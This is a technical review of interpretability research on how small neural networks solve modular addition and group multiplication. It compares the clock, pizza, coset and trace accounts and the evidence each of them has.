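Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80 per cent of the pairs, with p = 59, and compared two networks in detail. Model A, the pizza network, has constant attention. Its heads give both numbers the same weight whatever the numbers are, so they can add embeddings but not multiply them. Model B, the clock network, has ordinary attention. One sentence in the paper swaps the pizza and clock labels.

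The first measure, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to E(a) and E(b), averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, so a small change to either has the same effect on the logit, and the two gradients are identical. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing E(a) depends on b.

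The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits for correct answers. It is the average standard deviation of these logits within groups that share the same a − b, divided by their overall standard deviation. In a perfect pizza, the correct answer's logit depends only on a − b, so the measure is 0. In a perfect clock, all these logits are equal. In real clocks they vary slightly, and the measure is high if this variation does not depend on a − b.

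| Measure | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Both measures separate the networks clearly, but Model B does not match the ideal clock. Under the clock formula, the gradients on one circle differ in angle by w(a−b), so their similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages close to zero. Model B's score of 33 per cent suggests that it also does something more symmetrical, possibly passing on a plain sum of the embeddings alongside the products, as two heads do in the main network of Nanda and colleagues.

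Zhong and colleagues also removed everything from the embeddings except the plane of a single circle. Model A then got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. With three circles kept, Model A reached 91.4 per cent and Model B 100 per cent.

When each of Model A's three main circles was isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The two formulas share a factor, so the clock formula would explain about 80 per cent of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly. The 75 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of Model A's computation follows the clock algorithm.

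The result changes when all the circles are present. Yip and colleagues compared both formulas with the complete logits of a constant-attention network of the same design. The clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula, even though attention in this network cannot multiply.

They traced this to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is positive for nearly opposite numbers, where the pizza is weakest. The combined factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) is then

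|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − β · cos(w(a−b))

where β is the relative strength of the second frequency. With β = 0.42, a value chosen here for illustration, the factor for 2 + 8 modulo 13 rises from 0.12 to 0.53. Over all distances it stays between 0.42 and 0.72, instead of ranging from 0 to 1, so the logits look much more like a clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed that Model A also contains circles with doubled frequencies, which they called accompanying pizzas. They concluded that these circles have little influence by the end of training, because removing them only lowers accuracy to 99.7 per cent. This is compatible with the later finding, since a network can keep giving the right answers while the gap between the logits for right and wrong answers shrinks. A good fit between the complete logits and the clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies. Evidence from inside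 the network, such as attention heads that compute products, is more informative.

### Varying attention and width

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between the two designs. They replaced each head's table of attention weights, M, with

M′ = α · M + (1 − α) · J

where J is a table of ones. The attention rate α is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. (A background passage in the paper by Yip and colleagues gives this scale the wrong way round.) In one set of runs, every network had a residual stream 128 numbers wide, and α was drawn at random between 0 and 1. In another, the width also varied, from 32 to 512.

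At width 128, the networks changed from pizza to clock over a narrow range of attention rates. Most had either symmetrical gradients and low distance irrelevance, or the reverse. The researchers suggest that the networks in between may be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, because an attention weight remains a single number however wide the vectors are. Scale can therefore change which algorithm a network learns, even if the task and data stay the same.

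Extrapolating from this trend, they trained networks with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024. After several tries, one met their definition of a pizza, with gradient symmetricity 0.995 and distance irrelevance 0.156. Networks with ordinary attention can learn the clock, but evidently don't always do so.

The transition also appeared when the researchers changed the activation function, added an equals sign to the input or gave the two numbers separate embeddings. The stage of training matters too, since the logits of one network with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared.

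### Networks without clean circles

The sharp transition applies to only a minority of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues kept only the networks that answered every validation question correctly, then restricted their main analysis to those with circular embeddings.

| Layers | Share of accurate networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

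In some of the other networks, the embeddings lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The researchers left identifying their algorithms for later work, so for most of the accurate networks it is unknown whether they use a clock, a pizza or something else.

Some networks that failed the test may still have circles. The test takes the four directions in which the embeddings vary most and requires the waves along them to be at least 99.5 per cent pure on average. If a network has two circles of equal size, these directions can mix their frequencies, and the network then fails even though both circles are perfect. The shares in the table are therefore better read as the proportion of networks that are easy to classify than as the proportion that use circles.

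### Architecture or training seed

Zhong and colleagues mention seeds and initial weights among the causes of algorithmic diversity, but most of their evidence concerns architecture. Model A and Model B have different kinds of attention, and the runs in the main experiments differ in attention rate, and sometimes width, as well as in their random initialization, so this work does not prove that changing the seed alone can produce a different algorithm.

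Several comparisons come closer to isolating the seed:

| Comparison | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, ordinary attention | 5 | The same algorithm each time, with different frequencies |
| Yip and colleagues, constant attention | 151 | Mostly 3 to 5 frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values |
| Zhong and colleagues, ordinary attention, width 1,024 | "Several tries" | At least one pizza |

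The 151 networks differed in both their initial weights and the pairs they saw during training, so the results don't quite isolate the effect of the initial weights. In 100 of the networks, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the explanation of angle-doubling requires. In 78 of those 100, the output angles were close to twice the input angles at every frequency. The mechanism is common across seeds, but many networks don't show it in its clean form.

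Only the networks with a width of 1,024 provide direct evidence on whether the seed can determine if a network learns clock or pizza. The researchers had to try more than once with the same design, which suggests that it can. But the paper does not describe the other attempts, which might have produced clocks or networks without clean circles, and it does not report the proportion of each outcome.

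Zhong and colleagues also trained many runs of several simple network designs without attention, and again the clearest differences were between designs. Among networks that added the embeddings, those with two hidden layers were more pizza-like than those with one. Networks that placed the embeddings side by side instead of adding them were less likely to have circles and generally had very high distance irrelevance.

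These results suggest that the seed determines the frequencies in any design, while the architecture largely determines the odds of a clock or a pizza. Where a design allows both, the seed may determine which one a network learns, but the published runs are not enough to tell how often. Training a few hundred copies at one attention rate near the transition, with the same training pairs each time, would measure this. The permutation task that Li and colleagues studied is a better example of run-to-run variation, because GPT-2 learned each of two algorithms in about half of the runs.

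The size of the effect also depends on whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues dispute that they are different, and so do Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) in *On the geometry and topology of representations*.

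## Whether clock and pizza are the same algorithm

Two papers challenge the clock-and-pizza account. McCracken and colleagues accept that networks may contain clock or pizza circuits, but argue that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja are joint first authors of both papers, and the second paper takes its central assumption from the first.

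### A common description of neurons

Both arguments start from a neuron's pre-activation, the sum of its inputs before the MLP sets negative values to zero. In what the papers call the simple neuron model, the pre-activation is

N(a, b) = cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t)), with w = 2πk/p

The whole numbers s and t are the neuron's phases, so the neuron responds most strongly when a = s and b = t. It then adds an amount proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)) to the logit of each answer c. For example, with p = 13, s = 2 and t = 8, it responds most strongly to 2 + 8 and raises the logit of 10 the most.

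Neurons with different frequencies look different when their responses are plotted against the input a. For example, if p = 13, a neuron with frequency 5 that peaks at a = 0 has its next-highest responses at 5 and 8, so its plot jumps up and down. McCracken and colleagues reorder the inputs to match the neuron's frequency, here in steps of 8 (0, 8, 3, 11, 6 and so on), and the plot becomes one smooth wave. After this remapping, neurons from a network without attention and from the clock and pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues look alike.

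The similarity between the remapped neurons shows little more than that they are all roughly sinusoidal, because when p is prime, remapping turns any wave with a whole-number frequency into the same wave.

### Several coarse answers that single out one sum

By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. Suppose those remainders are 3 and 10. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and ten others, and the numbers that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and four others. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by doing two easier additions, modulo 7 and modulo 13, and combining the results.

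This doesn't work for a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of adjacent numbers on a neuron's circle. The table shows the half of each circle centred on the answer 10, for p = 13.

| Frequency | Step between neighbours | Numbers in the half-circle around 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11 |
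| 5 | 8 | 0, 2, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 |

Each frequency excludes only six of the 13 numbers, but 10 is the only number in all three rows. A trained network does a graded version of this, adding up the logits from every frequency so that the right answer gets the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call this procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

They also estimate how many frequencies it needs. If a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally, the right answer's logit is m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every other logit by more than δm if

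m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, which gives a threshold of 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. Most of the networks in the previous section used three to five frequencies. This agreement depends partly on the choice of ρ and δ, because other values give other thresholds, and McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values suit real networks. The prediction that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of p is more robust. The result also explains why retrained copies can differ so much in their frequencies, since almost any small set of frequencies works.

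The procedure does not describe every network that solves the task. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings use all the available frequencies (29 for p = 59). Adding either trained embeddings or another hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever the modulus has factors. The 5,000 networks they trained with a modulus of 66 did prefer frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. But the networks often learned only one such frequency alongside several others, which is not enough for the exact theorem, so the researchers broadened their hypothesis.

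Their account may also cover many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues could not classify. In one network, the neurons formed four groups, with frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42. The embeddings formed a circle when both plotted directions came from the same group, and a looping curve when they came from different groups.

### Why equal phases give a disc

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ask what shape the pre-activations form when all the neurons with one frequency are taken together. Suppose s = t for every neuron. The formula for the cosine of a difference then gives

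N(a, b) = (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) · cos(ws) + (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) · sin(ws)

Only cos(ws) and sin(ws) vary from neuron to neuron, so the group's pre-activations lie in a plane. The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b, so the points form the disc of the pizza algorithm.

If s and t are independent, the group needs four numbers for each input pair: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with a given by the position around one loop and b by the position around the other. According to the theorem, one of these two shapes is almost certain if s and t have the same distribution. The clock's products, such as cos(wa) · cos(wb), appear in neither case because the assumption that neurons are simple already excludes them from the model.

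To see which shape real networks have, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the trained Model A (pizza) and Model B (clock) from Zhong and colleagues' study. They plotted one group of neurons from each, with frequency 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B. In both, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. In a network that receives the two embeddings concatenated, four components each explained about 25 per cent of the variance, as expected for a torus.

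The filled disc is more informative than the number of components. A clock's cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) would also need only two components, but all the points would lie on the circumference of a circle, and pairs with the same sum would share a point.

The 99 per cent figure also limits how far the phases can differ. If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle γ, a fraction cos²(γ/2) of its variance lies in the plane of the disc. For that fraction to be at least 99 per cent, γ can typically be no more than about 11.5 degrees, or just under two steps on a circle of 59 numbers.

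### From the disc to the answer

If both kinds of network feed a disc into the MLP, both need the MLP to double the midpoint's angle. In the constant-attention networks that Yip and colleagues studied, many neurons do this together by approximating an integral. With φ as a neuron's preferred angle and θ = w(a+b)/2 as the half-angle of the answer, and leaving aside the distance factor, the integral is

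∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and φ runs once round the circle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's width reflects the neuron's weights, and its height is the value of the curve at φ. For the right answer, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785 if one of them points exactly at θ, and 16 would give 0.693. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons divided among four frequencies. Its angles are not perfectly even, which is one reason why a small error remains.

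Yip and colleagues also used the integral to calculate, from the weights alone, an upper limit on the error. The limits for the four frequencies are between 48 and 70 per cent, far above the real error of 3 to 5 per cent. They still provide a guarantee for every input, which a good fit to a sample would not.

ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the team measured the contribution of the |x| half separately. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of its variance and the clock formula 85 per cent. The clock formula explains more of the variance in the complete logits, because of the weaker waves at doubled frequencies. These waves may matter less in wider networks, because McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies faded as width increased. They trained 500 networks of each design at widths from 512 to about 16,000 neurons.

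The simple neuron model includes this mechanism as a special case, because a simple neuron writes its output at s + t, which is twice s when the phases are equal. The model therefore predicts, for a disc, the angle-doubling that Yip and colleagues found. However, their networks cannot multiply embeddings in the attention layer, so the finding does not establish whether a supposed clock also doubles angles. This could be tested by checking whether output angles are twice the input angles in networks with ordinary attention.

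### Hundreds of retrained copies

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained networks with p = 59 in four designs. Two designs use attention, one constant and one ordinary. The other two have no attention, and one adds the embeddings while the other concatenates them. According to the appendix, they trained 703 networks of each design, though the main text could be read as 703 in total.

To find each neuron's phases, they recorded the input pair that activates it most. They also estimated the phases from the centre of the neuron's activity. They compared designs by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical.

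| Designs compared | Distance, strongest input | Distance, centre of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
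| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two attention designs are the closest pair on both estimates, but they are not identical. The researchers drew 20,000 points from each distribution and shuffled the labels 50,000 times to see how often chance would produce a distance as large as the one observed. Every difference was statistically significant, including those in the first row. The tests probably overstate the certainty, because neurons from the same network are not independent. They also provide no evidence about products, because the method reads off two phases on the assumption that the neurons are simple.

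For networks with one to three layers, the researchers also counted the holes in each shape, using 100 seeds per model. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. The first layer mostly gave discs in three designs and a torus in the networks with concatenated embeddings. Later layers gave circles or discs. The software also classified some of the final logits as discs, but it had missed a small hole in every case the researchers checked by hand.

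### What the two measures detect

Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance clearly separated Model A from Model B, which they should not do if the networks are so similar. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this separation to unequal phases. The effect of changing E(a) depends on the neurons' values of s, and the effect of changing E(b) depends on t, so the gradients differ when the phases differ.

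The networks with concatenated embeddings support this explanation. They have no attention layer to perform multiplication, yet they have the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance expected of a clock. A clock-like score on these measures therefore does not prove that a network multiplies.

But a difference between the two attention designs remains. The researchers recalculated gradient symmetricity for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, instead of a random 100. The distance between constant and ordinary attention was 0.775 on this measure and 0.208 on distance irrelevance. The two designs without attention were 1.347 and 1.249 apart on the same measures. The paper's text describes the gap between the attention designs as small, but its table labels the 0.775 distance a "very strong difference". Individual networks overlap, so neither measure always identifies the design.

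Unequal phases also seem unable to explain Model B's gradient symmetricity of only 33 per cent. In the plotted group of neurons, the phases are too close together to make the gradients so different. Other groups might have larger phase differences, or the attention layer might contribute in another way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who describe attention as a weak non-linearity, report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. This fits Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding that some heads compute products. The claim that the clock never occurs therefore looks too strong, unless "clock" means a network that uses only that algorithm.

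Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhong and colleagues define a pizza by its output pattern, in which the logits depend on a − b, rather than by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the shape that enters the MLP. Model B can have a disc there without being a pizza under the original definition. The sum of its neurons' activations is largest when a and b are close, but the network never computes that unweighted sum, and its logits depend little on the distance between a and b.

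An intervention by McCracken and colleagues gives better evidence about how much multiplication matters. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons in the first MLP layer with fitted simple neurons, which contain no products. For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks still answered every question correctly, including those with ordinary attention. The products are therefore unnecessary for right answers in these networks, though they may still increase the right answer's lead over the others.

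The retrained copies also help show whether the seed can decide between clock and pizza when the design stays the same, which the earlier experiments left open. Networks with ordinary attention varied widely on both measures, from nearly as symmetric as the added-embedding networks to nearly as asymmetric as the concatenated ones. The seed evidently affects where a network falls in this range. A continuous range fits a mixture of mechanisms better than two separate classes.

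### Independent evidence for simple neurons

The theorem depends on neurons being simple. The main evidence for this in networks with ordinary attention comes from McCracken and colleagues, who also proved the theorem. Yip and colleagues offer independent evidence from networks with constant attention. In most neurons across their 151 networks, a single frequency explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the pre-activation.

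Several papers from 2026 are relevant to the assumption but do not respond directly to the two challenges. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports single-frequency neurons and aligned phases in two-layer networks. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trace such patterns to the statistics of the training data. In their analysis of two-layer networks, the symmetry of modular addition lets each frequency develop almost independently of the others during training.

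Other results show that simple neurons are not inevitable. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single neuron trained on the task does not always end up with one frequency. This exception is limited, because the disputed networks have hundreds of neurons or more. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) models neurons in networks with concatenated inputs both as square waves and as cosines. It proves that idealised networks of either kind almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width approaches infinity, so solving the task does not require sinusoidal neurons.

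None of these networks has trainable attention, so an independent group would need to repeat the fits on networks that have it to test the disputed case.

### When an abstraction covers too much

Whether two runs share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Retrained copies differ in their frequencies and in the phases of individual neurons. The relationship between a neuron's two phases varies less within a design than between designs. At the most general level, networks with trained embeddings place numbers on a few circles and add up the evidence from each.

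McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring connected points that programmers can implement with different data structures. In an appendix, they place their procedure at the first of David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the physical parts carry that out. On that reading, two networks could share the procedure and still use different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues claimed.

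Agreement between runs is weak evidence if almost any result would have fit the description. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so once researchers know that a neuron is sinusoidal, finding that it responds to an approximate coset adds no information. A neuron that responded to seven random numbers out of 13 would usually fail the definition, since only 78 of the 1,716 possible sets are approximate cosets. But some square-wave neurons would also pass, because a square wave can be positive on exactly the same half-circle as a sinusoid.

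A perfect clock and a perfect pizza would both fit the procedure if they used a suitable number of frequencies, so finding the procedure in every run cannot show which of the two a network uses. This finding can rule out other solutions, such as a memorised table of answers, and the prediction about the number of frequencies could have proved false.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle. This claim is similarly broad, because any network that starts with two numbers on circles and ends with their sum on a circle computes that map. Their claim about the first MLP layer is more specific, because a disc, unlike a clock's circle, is a linear projection of the torus.

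An abstraction may be too general if the networks it groups together respond differently to the same intervention. In the single-circle test by Zhong and colleagues, only Model A's accuracy depended on the distance between a and b. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem does not predict this difference between the models. It explains why a network needs several frequencies, but predicting which sums fail after a network loses a circle also requires knowing how the network processes each circle.

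## Group multiplication: one algorithm with different components in each run

Modular addition is one of many tasks that share a mathematical structure called a group. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and concluded that every run uses the same algorithm but builds it from different components. Two later papers on nearly identical networks dispute the team's description of the algorithm.

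### Groups and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element a has an inverse a⁻¹ that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113.

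The six permutations of three objects also form a group, where ab means applying b first and then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two turns A B C into B C A, while the reverse order gives C A B.

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that products are preserved:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The permutations of three objects can be represented by the 3×3 matrices that rearrange a list of three numbers. All six matrices leave a list of equal numbers unchanged. Removing that direction leaves a two-dimensional representation, in which the permutations rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split further. Another irreducible representation, the sign, is one-dimensional and assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

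### Scoring answers by the trace

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose, the network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them in the MLP, and gives each candidate answer c the logit

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity, and the trace of its matrix equals d, the dimension of the representation. No element has a larger trace, because the trace is the sum of the matrix's d eigenvalues, which all have absolute value 1. The sum equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1. If the representation assigns a different matrix to every element, only the right answer has this score.

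Suppose b swaps the first two of three objects and a swaps the last two. Applying b and then a moves the first object to the end.

| Candidate c | Two-dimensional trace | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first object to the end (right) | 2 | 1 |
| Leave the order unchanged | −1 | 1 |
| Move the last object to the front | −1 | 1 |
| Swap the first two | 0 | −1 |
| Swap the last two | 0 | −1 |
| Swap the first and last | 0 | −1 |

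The two-dimensional trace is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1. It is enough to identify the right answer. The sign alone can't separate the right answer from two of the wrong ones, but adding it to the trace raises the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different irreducible representation. The trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the clock algorithm's logit. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case of the trace algorithm, and choosing frequencies is a special case of choosing representations.

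### What varied between runs

The main network in the study multiplies permutations of five objects. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention, and it trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs. It learned the sign representation and the standard representation, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle representation. The traces of these two explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the standard representation's matrix ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that guessing would give.

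Chughtai and colleagues then trained this design and a one-layer transformer on seven groups, with four training seeds for each combination. Two of the groups are addition modulo 113 and modulo 118. Two consist of the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides. The others are the permutations of five objects, the permutations of six, and the even permutations of five. The table lists the representations each network learned for the group of all permutations of five objects, in the order it learned them.

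| Run | Without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign, standard-sign, standard, 5D (a) | Sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | Sign, standard, 5D (b) | Sign, standard |
| 4 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard |

The standard-sign representation multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign, and 5D stands for two five-dimensional representations. In 50 further runs without attention, networks most often learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. None learned the six-dimensional representation.

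The order of learning also varied. Networks learned the sign early in all these runs, but they did not always learn representations in order of increasing dimension. On the even permutations of five objects, one network without attention learned a five-dimensional representation before any three-dimensional one, while two others started with the four-dimensional one.

Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than networks without attention, despite having more parameters. For addition modulo 113, they used three or four frequencies, compared with 10 to 15 in the other networks. The larger counts probably overstate the difference. In one run, five of the 11 frequencies are doubles of others. Frequencies 14, 44, 48 and 50 are twice 7, 22, 24 and 25, and 41 is equivalent to 72, which is twice 36. These doubles may be the weak doubled waves that Yip and colleagues found in modular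 addition, since a frequency needed a correlation of only 0.005 with the logits to count. Without them, that network still has six frequencies, more than the transformers used.

Changing the size of the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons did not noticeably affect which representations the networks learned, though smaller networks often failed to generalise. Some small networks that did generalise dropped the sign representation late in training and learned a higher-dimensional one instead.

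The researchers take the shared algorithm as support for weak universality and the varying representations as evidence against the strong form. Their main network contained only two of the six possible circuits for its task, so studying only that network would have missed the other four. They still hope for a "periodic table" of features that covers all runs. The complete list of representations is known in advance for groups, but nobody has such a list for language.

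The choice of representations is not completely random, because standard appeared much more often than standard-sign. This puzzled the researchers, who had expected networks to learn mostly low-dimensional representations and to pick between these two at random. Standard-sign even performs better for the same total size of weights.

### A method based on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign of a permutation, where this only means multiplying 1s and −1s. They argue that the networks use cosets of subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group within the group, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that leave the fifth in place. Each of its cosets contains the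 permutations, out of all 120, that send that object to the same place.

One neuron in their explanation helps to rule out answers that move an object from position 5 to position 1. Permutation b moves the object to some position j, and permutation a takes whatever is in position i and moves it to position 1. The product ab therefore moves the object from 5 to 1 only if i = j. The neuron's input is

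v(i) − v(j), with v = 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 for positions 1 to 5

If i = j, the two terms cancel and the neuron stays off. A positive input means that ab does not move the object from 5 to 1, and the neuron lowers the logits of all permutations that do, relative to the others. A partner neuron with the signs reversed handles negative inputs. There are 25 combinations of starting and final position, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

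This method explains much of the evidence for the trace algorithm. Functions that are constant on cosets are built from a few representations, so the weights look as if the network had learned those particular representations. The logits would also correlate with the trace. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, and each of those objects corresponds to a coset that contains both ab and c.

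As evidence that the networks use cosets, Stander and colleagues report that removing every neuron whose values did not cluster by coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. They also made targeted changes to the networks, such as replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. In their view, the trace algorithm does not predict this drop.

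These interventions are poor evidence for cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on 128 networks that add modulo 53 (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). Those networks cannot use exact cosets, because 53 is prime, yet every intervention had the same kind of effect as in the permutation networks.

### An account that combines the two

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly. In all the networks they examined, each neuron uses a single representation and takes nearly constant values on cosets. But neither description specifies how the neurons work together. The trace account does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account allows many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers, and does not explain why each neuron uses only one representation.

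Their own explanation starts from a set of vectors that the representation permutes. In the triangle representation, these are the three corners of the triangle. In the standard representation of five objects, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. All neurons in the circuit project the vectors onto one shared direction, which gives numbers like the values of v in the coset example.

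For the standard representation, the score of a candidate c is then, up to a constant,

score(c) = −Σ ReLU(v(i) − v(j))

with one term for each object. As before, j is the position to which b moves the object. Now i is the position from which a would have to take it to put it where c does. For the right answer, i = j for every object, so the sum is zero. For a wrong answer, the differences are not all zero if the values of v are distinct. They add up to zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the score.

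In the three-object example, with the illustrative values v = 1, 0, −1, the right answer scores 0. Swapping the first two objects or the last two scores −1, and the other three candidates, including the swap of the first and last, score −2. The trace algorithm would give all three swaps the same score, yet the two-dimensional trace would still explain 80 per cent of the variance in these scores. The 84.8 per cent that Chughtai and colleagues measured in their main network is therefore weak evidence that the network computes a trace.

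The number of vectors also helps explain why standard is more common than standard-sign. Standard needs five vectors and so at least 25 neurons, whereas standard-sign needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, more than the 128 in the hidden layer. The explanation works less well for one of the five-dimensional representations, which needs only 36 neurons but was about as common as standard-sign in the 50 runs.

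### How much accuracy each explanation guarantees

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. Each program works in three steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation, and calculates by how much the right answer leads in it.
2. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
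3. It counts the inputs for which the lead exceeds this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

A program could also run the network on every input, but that requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let the program skip most of that work and give a high guarantee in less time. In the new account, the right answer's lead in the idealised network is the same for all inputs, so checking one input is enough for the first step.

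| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| Permuted vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, but most networks received one close to either 100 per cent or zero. For 45 of the 100 networks, the guarantee was at least 95 per cent. Another 45 visibly departed from the explanation. In some of these, the neurons did not share one direction, and these networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The 55 networks without either problem had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent.

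The guarantee of zero for cosets does not refute that account, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They did not build a separate program for the trace algorithm. A high guarantee is more informative than a zero because it is a proof about the network's actual weights.

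The new explanation also fits some groups better than others. By the same inspection, 48 per cent of networks trained on permutations of four objects did not match it, compared with 78 per cent of those trained on the even permutations of five objects.

### Whether two runs are the same

As with the clock and the pizza, whether two runs learned the same circuit can depend on how the circuit is described. Stander and colleagues found neurons that respond to cosets of a ten-element subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon. These neurons used one of two five-dimensional representations, depending on the run. Under the trace account these are two circuits, but Stander and colleagues consider them the same circuit with identical behaviour.

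Two runs can also match under one description and differ in ways it leaves out. In the table of five-object networks, runs 2 and 4 without attention both learned sign and then standard, so they match under the trace account. However, the traces explain 85 per cent of the variance in the logits of one run and 59 per cent in the other. A different shared direction could produce this gap, because it changes the values of v and therefore the scores of wrong answers. Neither paper tests this explanation on these two networks.

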